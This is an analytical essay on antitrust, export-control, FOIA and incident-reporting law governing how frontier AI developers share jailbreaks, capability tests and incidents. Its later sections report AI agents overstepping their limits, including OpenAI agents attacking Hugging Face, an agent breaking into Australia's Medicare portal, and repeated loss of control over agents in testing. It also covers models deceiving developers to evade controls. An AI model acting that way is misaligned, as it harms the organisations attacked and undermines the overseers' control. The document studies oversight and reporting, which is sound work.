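These plaintiffs complain that the product improved more slowly than it would have under competition while its price stayed the same, whereas antitrust plaintiffs usually complain of a price increase. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". In a hypothetical example, a $20 monthly subscription would have been worth $25 by next summer, but a slowdown leaves it worth only $22. Each subscriber loses $3 a month, so ten million subscribers lose $30 million a month, or $90 million after trebling. In a real trial, the plaintiffs would have to prove how good an unbuilt model would have been.

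The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and Stan reports that they rely on no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. That month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

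Competitors can form an agreement without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter, addressed to all of them, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on later showings of their films. Most complied. The Supreme Court found an agreement among the distributors because each knew that the others had received the same invitation. The Buist plaintiffs could argue that an essay addressed to the whole industry is a similar invitation.

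But their case has several problems. Musk promised nothing in his three words of approval. Altman committed OpenAI only to admitting outside evaluators, which doesn't restrict output. Amodei also wrote that some coordination would need government support, which is odd to include in an offer that rivals could accept within hours. None of the quoted statements sets a speed limit, a duration or a way to catch a company that cheats. The film distributors, by contrast, had received precise terms and then changed how they did business.

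The plaintiffs also concede that any slowdown has not yet affected the products, since the alleged agreement dates from September and models take months to develop. But they argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models. That may be enough to seek an injunction against future harm, but damages require an actual loss.

The plaintiffs' use of the waiver request seems unfair to the companies. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Yet they treat Amodei's public request as a sign of guilt. A company might ask for a waiver because it knows its plans are illegal, or because its lawyers are unsure and want to avoid a lawsuit.

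The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Under the Professional Engineers decision, the plaintiffs can accept that the companies are sincere without weakening their case much.

By 3 October the court had not certified a class, and the parties had not settled. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December 2026. The court will probably consider early on whether the plaintiffs have alleged enough facts to make an agreement plausible, which the Supreme Court has required since 2007. Their case looks fairly weak on this point unless the working group discussed the pace of development. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages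 and might find better evidence.

The same four developers and Meta also face a lawsuit for moving too fast. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (November 2026) seeks an injunction for Public Citizen and three other nonprofits under California's law on unfair business practices. It opens with the OpenAI escape and alleges that the company took days to discover it. If a court ordered the companies to pause, the antitrust risk would be low because they would be obeying a legal duty, as in the fourth version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

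### Whether the companies should get an exemption

The companies' best argument is that slowing down alone would put any of them at a commercial disadvantage. If Anthropic spends six extra months on safety and OpenAI does not, Anthropic loses customers and the world still gets the less cautious model. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The Buist plaintiffs quote the words about commercial advantage against him. A company that says it will slow down only if its rivals do is describing an ordinary collective action problem, though a cartel would describe its problem in much the same way.

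Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit development. The two requests can be consistent, because a company worried about a race might want either a law or an agreement to end it, though Ferguson may still be right about the companies' motives.

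The Trump administration went further and called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their market position against newcomers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would be much broader than the waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay. President Trump had also rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

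A slowdown might not protect the leading companies from competition, because if only they slowed down, everyone else could catch up. The claim that it would protect them is more plausible if an antitrust exemption comes with safety standards that only large companies can afford to meet. An agreement could also benefit the leaders without keeping anyone out, because they could spend less on research and computing while charging the same subscription prices. This is the more usual antitrust concern, and it is close to what the Buist plaintiffs allege.

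Some critics object to the companies being in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubted that the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they did not reject safety talks entirely. They proposed a way to structure them until Washington has better leadership.

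Most of the antitrust specialists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce polled in November opposed an antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the most common view was that guidance would be useful. One expert wanted prompt business review letters from the Justice Department or advisory opinions from the FTC, and warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. One wanted neither guidance nor an exemption, and argued that the government should regulate frontier AI directly. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without clear limits.

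These experts are probably right about most safety cooperation, but guidance would do little to protect a real agreement to slow development, because it does not bind private plaintiffs like those who brought Buist. A company that wanted to promise its rivals that it would pause development would need a statute to be reasonably safe from liability, and Congress does not appear to have passed one.

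Amodei seems to have moved toward the two versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme with the least antitrust risk, pausing by law and pausing alone. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and he described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. In September, the second step of his plan was for companies to coordinate. By November, he described that step as democratic governments and industry working together.

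### What this means for ordinary warnings

The Buist plaintiffs are suing over an alleged agreement to slow development. They are not challenging the exchange of jailbreaks, and a win would not make it illegal. But the way they built their case should make companies more careful about how they warn each other.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that Google warns Anthropic in March and both companies then delay their next models from April to June. If they had never spoken, the similar delays would be weak evidence of an agreement. The private warning makes the evidence stronger, especially if it includes the sentence "we are holding ours until June". A plaintiff would argue that Google made an offer and Anthropic accepted it by delaying too.

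The companies can avoid most of this risk without weakening the warning. Google can describe the capability, the tests that revealed it and any safeguards that worked, but leave out its release plans. It should not ask Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic can run its own tests, make its own decision and record its reasons. It may well decide to delay, which it is free to do.

Sharing information about jailbreaks is less likely to look like an agreement to slow development than sharing information about dangerous capabilities. A company that learns of a new jailbreak will usually build a filter and keep selling its model. A company that learns that models of a certain size can hack hospitals may have no good response except to wait, so it is more likely to behave as though it had agreed to a pause. Lawyers will therefore worry most about warnings of dangerous capabilities, which are the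 most important ones to share, and the September dispute has given them a real lawsuit to cite.

The companies may also have made it harder to get help with ordinary information sharing by asking for it alongside permission to slow development. Opponents of the exemption have focused on agreements to limit development. The FTC chair and the administration would have much less to object to if the companies separately requested guidance on sharing warnings, with no commitments about releases.

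## Protecting secrets and hazardous details

Even if Congress exempted every safety warning from antitrust law, companies would still have reasons to withhold some. A warning can reveal trade secrets, expose a customer or contain instructions that help an attacker. A company can deal with most of these risks by editing the warning. Editing helps less with the fear of regulation, because the government would still learn that the company's model is dangerous.

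### What a company risks by sharing

Suppose a company's safety staff read a flagged conversation and find that a customer who works in a university laboratory has come across a jailbreak that makes the company's model explain how to grow a dangerous virus.

A jailbreak reveals little about a company's business, but an explanation of why it works might reveal training methods that a rival could copy. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that competitors might exploit descriptions of new models and even logs of real incidents. The law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that sends one to a rival without a confidentiality agreement might lose that protection. A government agency does not sell a competing model, so the main commercial risk of sharing with one is that the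 information leaks or that the agency has to release it.

The conversation may also contain the customer's name and details of unpublished research. A rival could use these to win the customer's business. A government could open an investigation, which would be much worse for a customer who had asked an innocent question.

Contracts that promise customers confidentiality often allow disclosures that the law requires, but this exception does not cover a voluntary warning to a rival or a government. A company may therefore find it easier to hand over information under a legal order than to volunteer it.

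Export control law mainly complicates sharing with rivals and foreign governments. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. Frontier companies employ many researchers from abroad, so a technical message to a rival's safety team could reach someone the sender needed a licence to share it with. It is unclear how much safety information these rules cover. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was also unclear in October 2026 whether the Trump administration's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

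A warning is also a dated record that the company knew about a danger. If somebody later used the jailbreak to hurt people, the victims' lawyers would ask for the warning, no matter who had received it. But the company's own test records would show much the same thing, so sharing probably adds less to its liability than lawyers fear. Kolt and colleagues raise the concern that a legal duty to disclose test results might lead some developers to test less rigorously. The recipient takes on some risk too, since a company that ignores a warning looks worse in court than one that never received it.

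Finally, the details in a warning could help an attacker. Criminals might intercept it, or somebody at the receiving organisation might misuse it. The risk depends more on how many people read the warning and how well they protect it than on whether the recipient is a rival or a government.

### Why telling a government is different

Unlike a rival, the government can order a company to withdraw a product after learning of a flaw in it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department shut down Claude Fable 5 over the alleged jailbreak, giving Anthropic 90 minutes to suspend worldwide access to that model and another, Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). The department later let undisclosed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and lifted all the controls on 30 June. A company thinking of telling officials about a similar jailbreak now has to consider that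 it might lose a flagship product for 18 days, although the government's power to act is also a good reason to warn it.

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum says it expects companies to limit what they share if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to file reports.

Sharing information with the government carries another risk that sharing it with rival companies does not, because anyone can request federal agencies' records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, asked the Commerce Department and the White House science office for the text of the administration's review framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. It did not ask for jailbreaks or test results, but another requester could. FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but an agency might apply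 the exemption wrongly, and it does not clearly cover a detail that is dangerous but has no commercial value.

### Five tools, in order

The company with the virus jailbreak would first remove whatever the recipient does not need, such as the customer's name and research. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an incident report to other developers should describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

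The company might also remove its own name to protect its reputation, but this works poorly in a small group. Each member of the Forum would know that an anonymous report came from one of the other five. If only two of those offered a model with the affected feature, a member would have a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can reveal a developer's identity. The researchers propose sharing anonymous versions with other developers and outside experts, but giving the name to any government body that can keep it secure.

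Other developers mainly need to stop the jailbreak, so the company could first send them a filter that blocks it, and send the jailbreak itself a few weeks later. Recipients cannot tell whether the filter works on their own models without trying the attack, but the company could offer to run that test for them. A skilled engineer can also sometimes work out the attack from the filter, so the filter needs protection too.

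The company should then mark how widely the information may be shared. Cybersecurity teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by an international association of incident response teams. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) gives simplified definitions of the labels.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
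| TLP:RED | Only the people in the original exchange |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Only people inside the recipient's organisation |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in that organisation, and those who depend on it for cybersecurity information |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers and partner organisations, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are not legally binding. US government policy is to follow them for cybersecurity information that a company volunteers, unless they conflict with existing law or policy. FOIA is an existing law, so a red label alone would not keep a record from a requester.

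A contract has more force. The Forum's agreement allows members to use shared information only for the purposes it covers. If a rival misused a company's information, the company could presumably sue, although it would have trouble proving the misuse. Contracts are less useful with a government agency because it cannot promise to ignore a valid FOIA request.

The last tool is a trusted intermediary, which can remove the sender's name, combine several reports into one and record who received them. The Frontier Model Forum does some of this work for its members. Its February 2026 update describes legal and technical infrastructure for exchanging information confidentially while protecting intellectual property. However, an intermediary may hold several companies' secrets in one place, so a single breach could expose them all.

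Software could make some of this trust unnecessary. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation across organisations. In principle, a government tester could put questions to a company's model, and both sides would learn the score without the company seeing the questions or the tester seeing how the model works. This is still a research project, and a score is much easier to share this way than an explanation.

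### What the 2015 cybersecurity act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also protects against several of these other risks, but like its antitrust exemption, these protections cover only cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A temporary extension keeps the act in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

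A company has to do some editing first. Under the part of the act in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, it must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, either by reviewing each item or by using software. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* contains the protections for what the company then gives to the federal government:

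- **Disclosure.** Agencies must withhold the information from the public "without discretion". State and local disclosure laws do not apply to it either.
- **Privilege and secrets.** The company does not waive any legal privilege or trade secret protection by submitting the information.
- **Permitted uses.** Agencies may use it only for listed purposes. These include cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of death or serious harm, and prosecuting certain crimes, such as identity theft and espionage.
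- **Regulation.** No government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. But it can inform new rules on the security of information systems, if the regulator has specific authority over cyber threats.
- **Lawsuits.** Courts must promptly dismiss claims against a company for sharing or receiving information in line with the act. Receiving a warning does not create a duty to act on it.

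The rule on regulation protects only "lawful" practices, so a company cannot escape punishment for an illegal one by reporting it. To be protected from lawsuits, a company that submits information to the government electronically generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system. A company that emailed CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, might not qualify.

When one company shares an indicator with another, the act requires the recipient to obey any lawful restriction the sender places on it. This arguably gives a TLP label legal force it would otherwise lack.

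The Department of Homeland Security's system is designed for speed and automatically passes indicators to all the appropriate federal agencies. That makes sense for an attacker's internet address, but it would be a bad way to send instructions for growing a virus, even if the act covered them.

### What the Forum's director asked Congress for

In his testimony of 4 June 2026, Meserole asked for guidance on antitrust law, export control law and the treatment of sensitive information that companies volunteer to agencies, including when it might become public.

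These requests were modest, since he did not ask for immunity or a new FOIA exemption. Guidance would probably help most with export controls, because the Commerce Department writes the rules and issues the licences. It would help less with disclosure, where a court can overrule an agency's decision to withhold a record.

Eight days later, the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic in what Protect Democracy called a novel context. The companies were evidently right to find this area of law uncertain. Meserole's question about volunteered information could also cover whether an agency could use it against the company that supplied it, but the only danger he specified was public disclosure.

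The 2015 act already settles most of that question for cyber threat indicators. The Forum's agreement also covers information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and companies have no comparable answer for those.

### An early proposal for who gets what

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed a framework that sorts information into three categories to decide what a developer should share and with whom. Some co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the paper reflects a developer's concerns as well as those of outside researchers.

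| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data, computing power, upcoming training runs, planned uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities | Government, other developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, staff and customer screening | Government, other developers and independent experts |

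A reciprocity rule would address the free-rider problem by giving information only to developers that contribute it. Developers could also pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. The paper suggests that developers tell only some government agencies about the most dangerous capabilities. If a legislature made the framework compulsory, it could add penalties for misreporting and safe harbours from liability.

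The categories overlap, as the paper admits. A technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a valuable capability, so it is unclear whether rivals should get it. A more serious weakness is that the framework sorts information mainly by commercial sensitivity. Evidence that a model can guide somebody through making a dangerous pathogen counts as a risk, so rivals and outside experts would receive it, while a list of computer hardware would go only to the government. The framework relies on secure channels and careful recipients to prevent misuse. Sorting everything a second time, by how much it would help an attacker, would be safer.

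Parts of the framework now exist, though nothing shows that the paper caused them. The Forum's voluntary agreement provides for information exchange between developers but lacks the reciprocity rule. On the government side, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert reports that these developers may provide models with reduced safeguards and evaluators from across the government may take part. An executive order the next month asked companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. None of these arrangements appears to give independent experts the regular access that Kolt and colleagues wanted.

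### One test result in three versions

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, on 200 questions about practical problems in growing a dangerous virus. Its previous model answered 60 correctly, and the new one answers 140. Four of the new model's answers solve problems that the company's own biologists could not solve. The company suspects that a set of laboratory protocols in the training data caused the improvement, and a version trained without them answers only 80 correctly. The company plans to release the new model in March.

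| | CAISI | Other Forum members | An independent virologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Judge the threat to national security | Check and fix their own models | Judge whether the test measures real danger |
| Included | All scores, the four answers, the training data, the release date | The test method, the fact that the model crossed a danger threshold, the type of protocol to remove | The test method, harmless sample questions, the approximate score |
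| Left out | Customers' information | Exact scores, the four answers, the full list of training data, the release date | The four answers, the training data, the release date |
| Limits | A small team of biologists, in a classified setting if possible | TLP:AMBER+STRICT and the covered uses | TLP:RED and a confidentiality contract |

The other developers learn the most useful fact, which is that removing one kind of protocol made the model much less dangerous. This fits the framework of Kolt and colleagues, who would give the full list of biological training data only to the government but count a decision to leave out dangerous papers as a mitigation that other developers should hear about. Editing cannot completely hide from the other developers that the company has a capable new model.

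The virologist's version is the least satisfactory, because whether the model is dangerous depends largely on the four missing answers. The company could show the virologist those answers in person, in a room without phones, or CAISI could ask its own specialists and tell the virologist only what they concluded.

Because the 2015 act does not cover virology results, CAISI would have to rely on FOIA's ordinary exemptions, such as those for confidential business information and classified records. CAISI's May agreements allow testing in classified environments.

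### Whether confidentiality is an excuse

Critics can fairly object that companies use safety as a pretext for protecting their business. Each company decides for itself what is hazardous, and it can apply that label to an embarrassing test score as well as to instructions for making a virus. Outsiders cannot check whether the label is accurate because they cannot see the document.

The administration's review framework is a good example of secrecy that is hard to justify. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had still not released it the next month (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read it, but open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted it published. The White House could remove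 any passages that might help a developer cheat on the tests. But rules on who submits a model, and when, would not help anyone build a weapon, and a company that knows them early can plan around them.

The objection is much weaker for the four virology answers, because publishing them would be dangerous even if the company had no competitors. Many documents are both commercially sensitive and hazardous, like the list of training data in the example, which is a trade secret and a partial guide to making a dangerous model.

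A company can reasonably remove commercially sensitive details from a rival's copy, but commercial sensitivity is a poor reason to hide a dangerous capability from an agency that can protect the information. Kolt and colleagues would send the most commercially sensitive material to governments because governments can protect it.

Outsiders could also check claims of secrecy without seeing the secrets. In its FOIA requests, Protect Democracy asked for a "Vaughn index", named after a 1973 court case, in which an agency describes each document it is withholding and explains why. The Forum could publish something similar once a year, giving the number of jailbreaks, threats and capabilities of concern that its members had shared, how serious they were, and how long members took to share them. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a combined total of 40 jailbreaks, and nobody could work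 out from it which company had the most. Neither trade secrets nor the danger of helping attackers is a convincing reason to withhold such figures.

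## Sharing with governments, researchers and civil society

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange reaches only other developers, one of the four groups named in the White House fact sheet. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum called the exchange a pilot among its six members and said it was working to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". Almost three years earlier, its founders had promised a mechanism that would include governments.

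The Forum says it began by sharing information among its members because they are building the technical solutions to these risks. That makes sense for jailbreaks, since a ministry cannot repair a company's model, but less sense for a model that can break into hospital networks. Hospitals have to defend themselves whatever the developers do, and they would probably expect the government to warn them.

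Outsiders therefore learn about AI risks mostly when companies publish some of their findings, file reports that the law requires, or let government institutes test their models.

### Letting governments test models

The US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the institute, now CAISI, has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models from several companies.

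| Arrangement | What the two sides exchange | When | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute with OpenAI and Anthropic (August 2024) | Access to major new models, in return for test results and advice | Before and after release | No, it is voluntary |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) | Access to models, often with safeguards reduced or removed, in return for feedback | Before and after release | No, it is voluntary |
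| UK AI Security Institute with several developers | Access to models and their safeguards, in return for test results | Often before release | No, it is voluntary |

Testers learn more if they can switch the safeguards off. Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 questions about making a pathogen with its safeguards on, and 70 with them off. An ordinary user could get roughly 5 answers, and somebody with a very good jailbreak could get 70. A government that saw only the first figure would badly underestimate the danger.

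According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's announcement gives no results and does not break the total down by company.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's tests had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other weaknesses to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that the UK institute, which tested its safeguards against biological misuse, had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In these cases the most useful information went from government to the company, which the pledge's heading also covers.

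None of these agreements requires a company to hand over a model, wait for the results or follow the advice. NIST says they drive "voluntary product improvements". But a company may not feel entirely free to refuse, because the government has other powers. The agreements do not protect a company from those powers. Anthropic had an agreement when the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, shut down Claude Fable 5 in June.

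The UK institute publishes more of its results. In April 2026 it reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex simulated network attack, and Meserole cited that report to Congress. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards off, took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

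The published result describes a capability of concern, the category of information for which the Forum has given no example of sharing between its members. Anthropic, a hospital and the Australian government could all read it on the same day. Publishing this kind of result seems safe enough, because it reveals what a model can do without explaining how to make the model do it.

The government agreements still leave gaps. The 2024 and 2026 announcements do not name Amazon or Meta, which belong to the Forum, or any of the smaller companies that signed the pledge. They do name xAI, which never signed it. It is also unclear whether CAISI passes on what it learns to other companies. If it found a jailbreak in Microsoft's model that probably worked on Google's too, it would be well placed to warn Google, but NIST has not said whether CAISI may do so.

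A company can also tell officials about a risk without giving them a model. In its May brief, the Forum gives the example of a developer briefing an agency on a new capability or on early results from its own testing. The public cannot see how often developers use their voluntary channels for this.

### When the law requires a report

In 2023 companies in the United States and Europe had no general legal duty to tell a government that a frontier model had caused serious harm. California and the European Union have since created one, and New York has passed a similar law that was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

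| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
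| The EU's AI Act, with enforcement since August 2026 | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", which the EU's code of practice interprets as 2 to 15 days | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

These laws require companies to tell governments about serious incidents, which is one part of the pledge. They are more reliable than a promise because a company that doesn't report risks a fine. But they cover much less than the pledge does, and what companies must report depends heavily on how a law defines an incident, as California's shows.

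SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and loss of control over a model, each of which counts only if it causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

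An AI agent could therefore escape from a laboratory, break into a company's servers and copy its files without triggering a report. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The next month, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

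The Frontier Model Forum argues that less serious incidents should be reported voluntarily. That is reasonable when a model tries to bypass an access restriction in a test environment, fails and stops. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to California's attorney general. A reporting threshold that leaves such an event to voluntary sharing is probably too high, and lowering it to include successful break-ins at other organisations would not send the state large numbers of trivial reports.

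California also limits who can receive the reports it collects. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, lets the attorney general or the emergency office pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but does not list other developers or outside researchers. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the company avoids public disclosure through that law, one of the main risks of reporting to a government.

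Companies also send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the public will get an annual report that combines and anonymises the incidents. Researchers could use this report to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but an engineer at another company could not use it to fix anything.

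*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence for later policy. It says California still needs to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. One contributor has since moved to the state's emergency office and another to Anthropic, so people who worked on the report are now on both sides of the reporting system.

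California has meanwhile tried to get information through subpoenas. On 16 November it sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI allegedly supplied blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

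These are one side's allegations, and a company facing a lawsuit has reasons to limit what it shares. On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release tests, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026).

### Europe's version

The EU's reporting duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice gives companies 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Meta refused to sign the code but must still report without undue delay.

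Under the code, a company's first report can be short, and the company adds details in later ones. This answers one of the Forum's objections to reporting laws. In its May brief, the Forum warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that a company has already found the cause of an incident. A company can report within five days that its model broke into a server, even if it does not yet know why the server failed.

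*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It concludes that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The difficulty probably concerns unreleased models, because the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, while the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models in internal testing.

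European officials can request information from AI companies instead of waiting for them to report it. The AI Office has had powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other organisations, although lawyers disputed how far the AI Act reached. The European Commission was still questioning both companies in November.

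The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit had to examine 80 incidents from one company, and each took two people one week, the work would occupy about a tenth of its staff for a year. The unit could manage that, but ten companies with as many incidents each would occupy roughly all its staff.

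Under all three laws, a developer whose system has the same flaw learns of an incident only if the authority or the first company decides to share it.

### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, far beyond the AI developers. The plan told the Department of Homeland Security to set up the center with CAISI and the White House's cyber director. Banks, hospitals and water utilities already use ISACs to warn each other about cyberattacks.

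The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. That June, Meserole gave Congress a list of existing channels that included the established ISACs but no AI-ISAC.

His argument for strengthening existing channels instead of creating new ones is strongest for the organisations that receive the information. Suppose OpenAI learns that criminals are using AI agents to break into a type of pump controller. A water utility needs to know which controller to patch and what an attack looks like, but it doesn't need the jailbreak the criminals used or an explanation of how the model works. The water industry's ISAC already sends out warnings like this, and utilities are more likely to read a message from it than from an unfamiliar AI body.

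The argument is weaker for those sending the information. Somebody has to turn a discovery about a model into advice for water utilities, but it is not obvious who. The Forum's exchange includes only its members, and CAISI mainly measures and tests models. A developer could contact each industry's ISAC itself, but it may not know which industries are exposed, since the criminals' next target might be a hospital that uses the same controller.

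A small team could fill this gap by receiving findings from developers, rewriting them and sending them to the existing ISACs. It could be part of CAISI or the Department of Homeland Security and would not need members or an exchange of its own. This would be closer to Meserole's advice than to a full AI-ISAC. It would also help smaller organisations, which he described as likely targets because AI means it takes less effort to attack organisations that were once not worth attacking.

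### A test case in Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

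The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
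| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |

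OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. If it did not know about the breach during the first 54 days, that was a failure of monitoring, and no information-sharing channel could have helped during that time.

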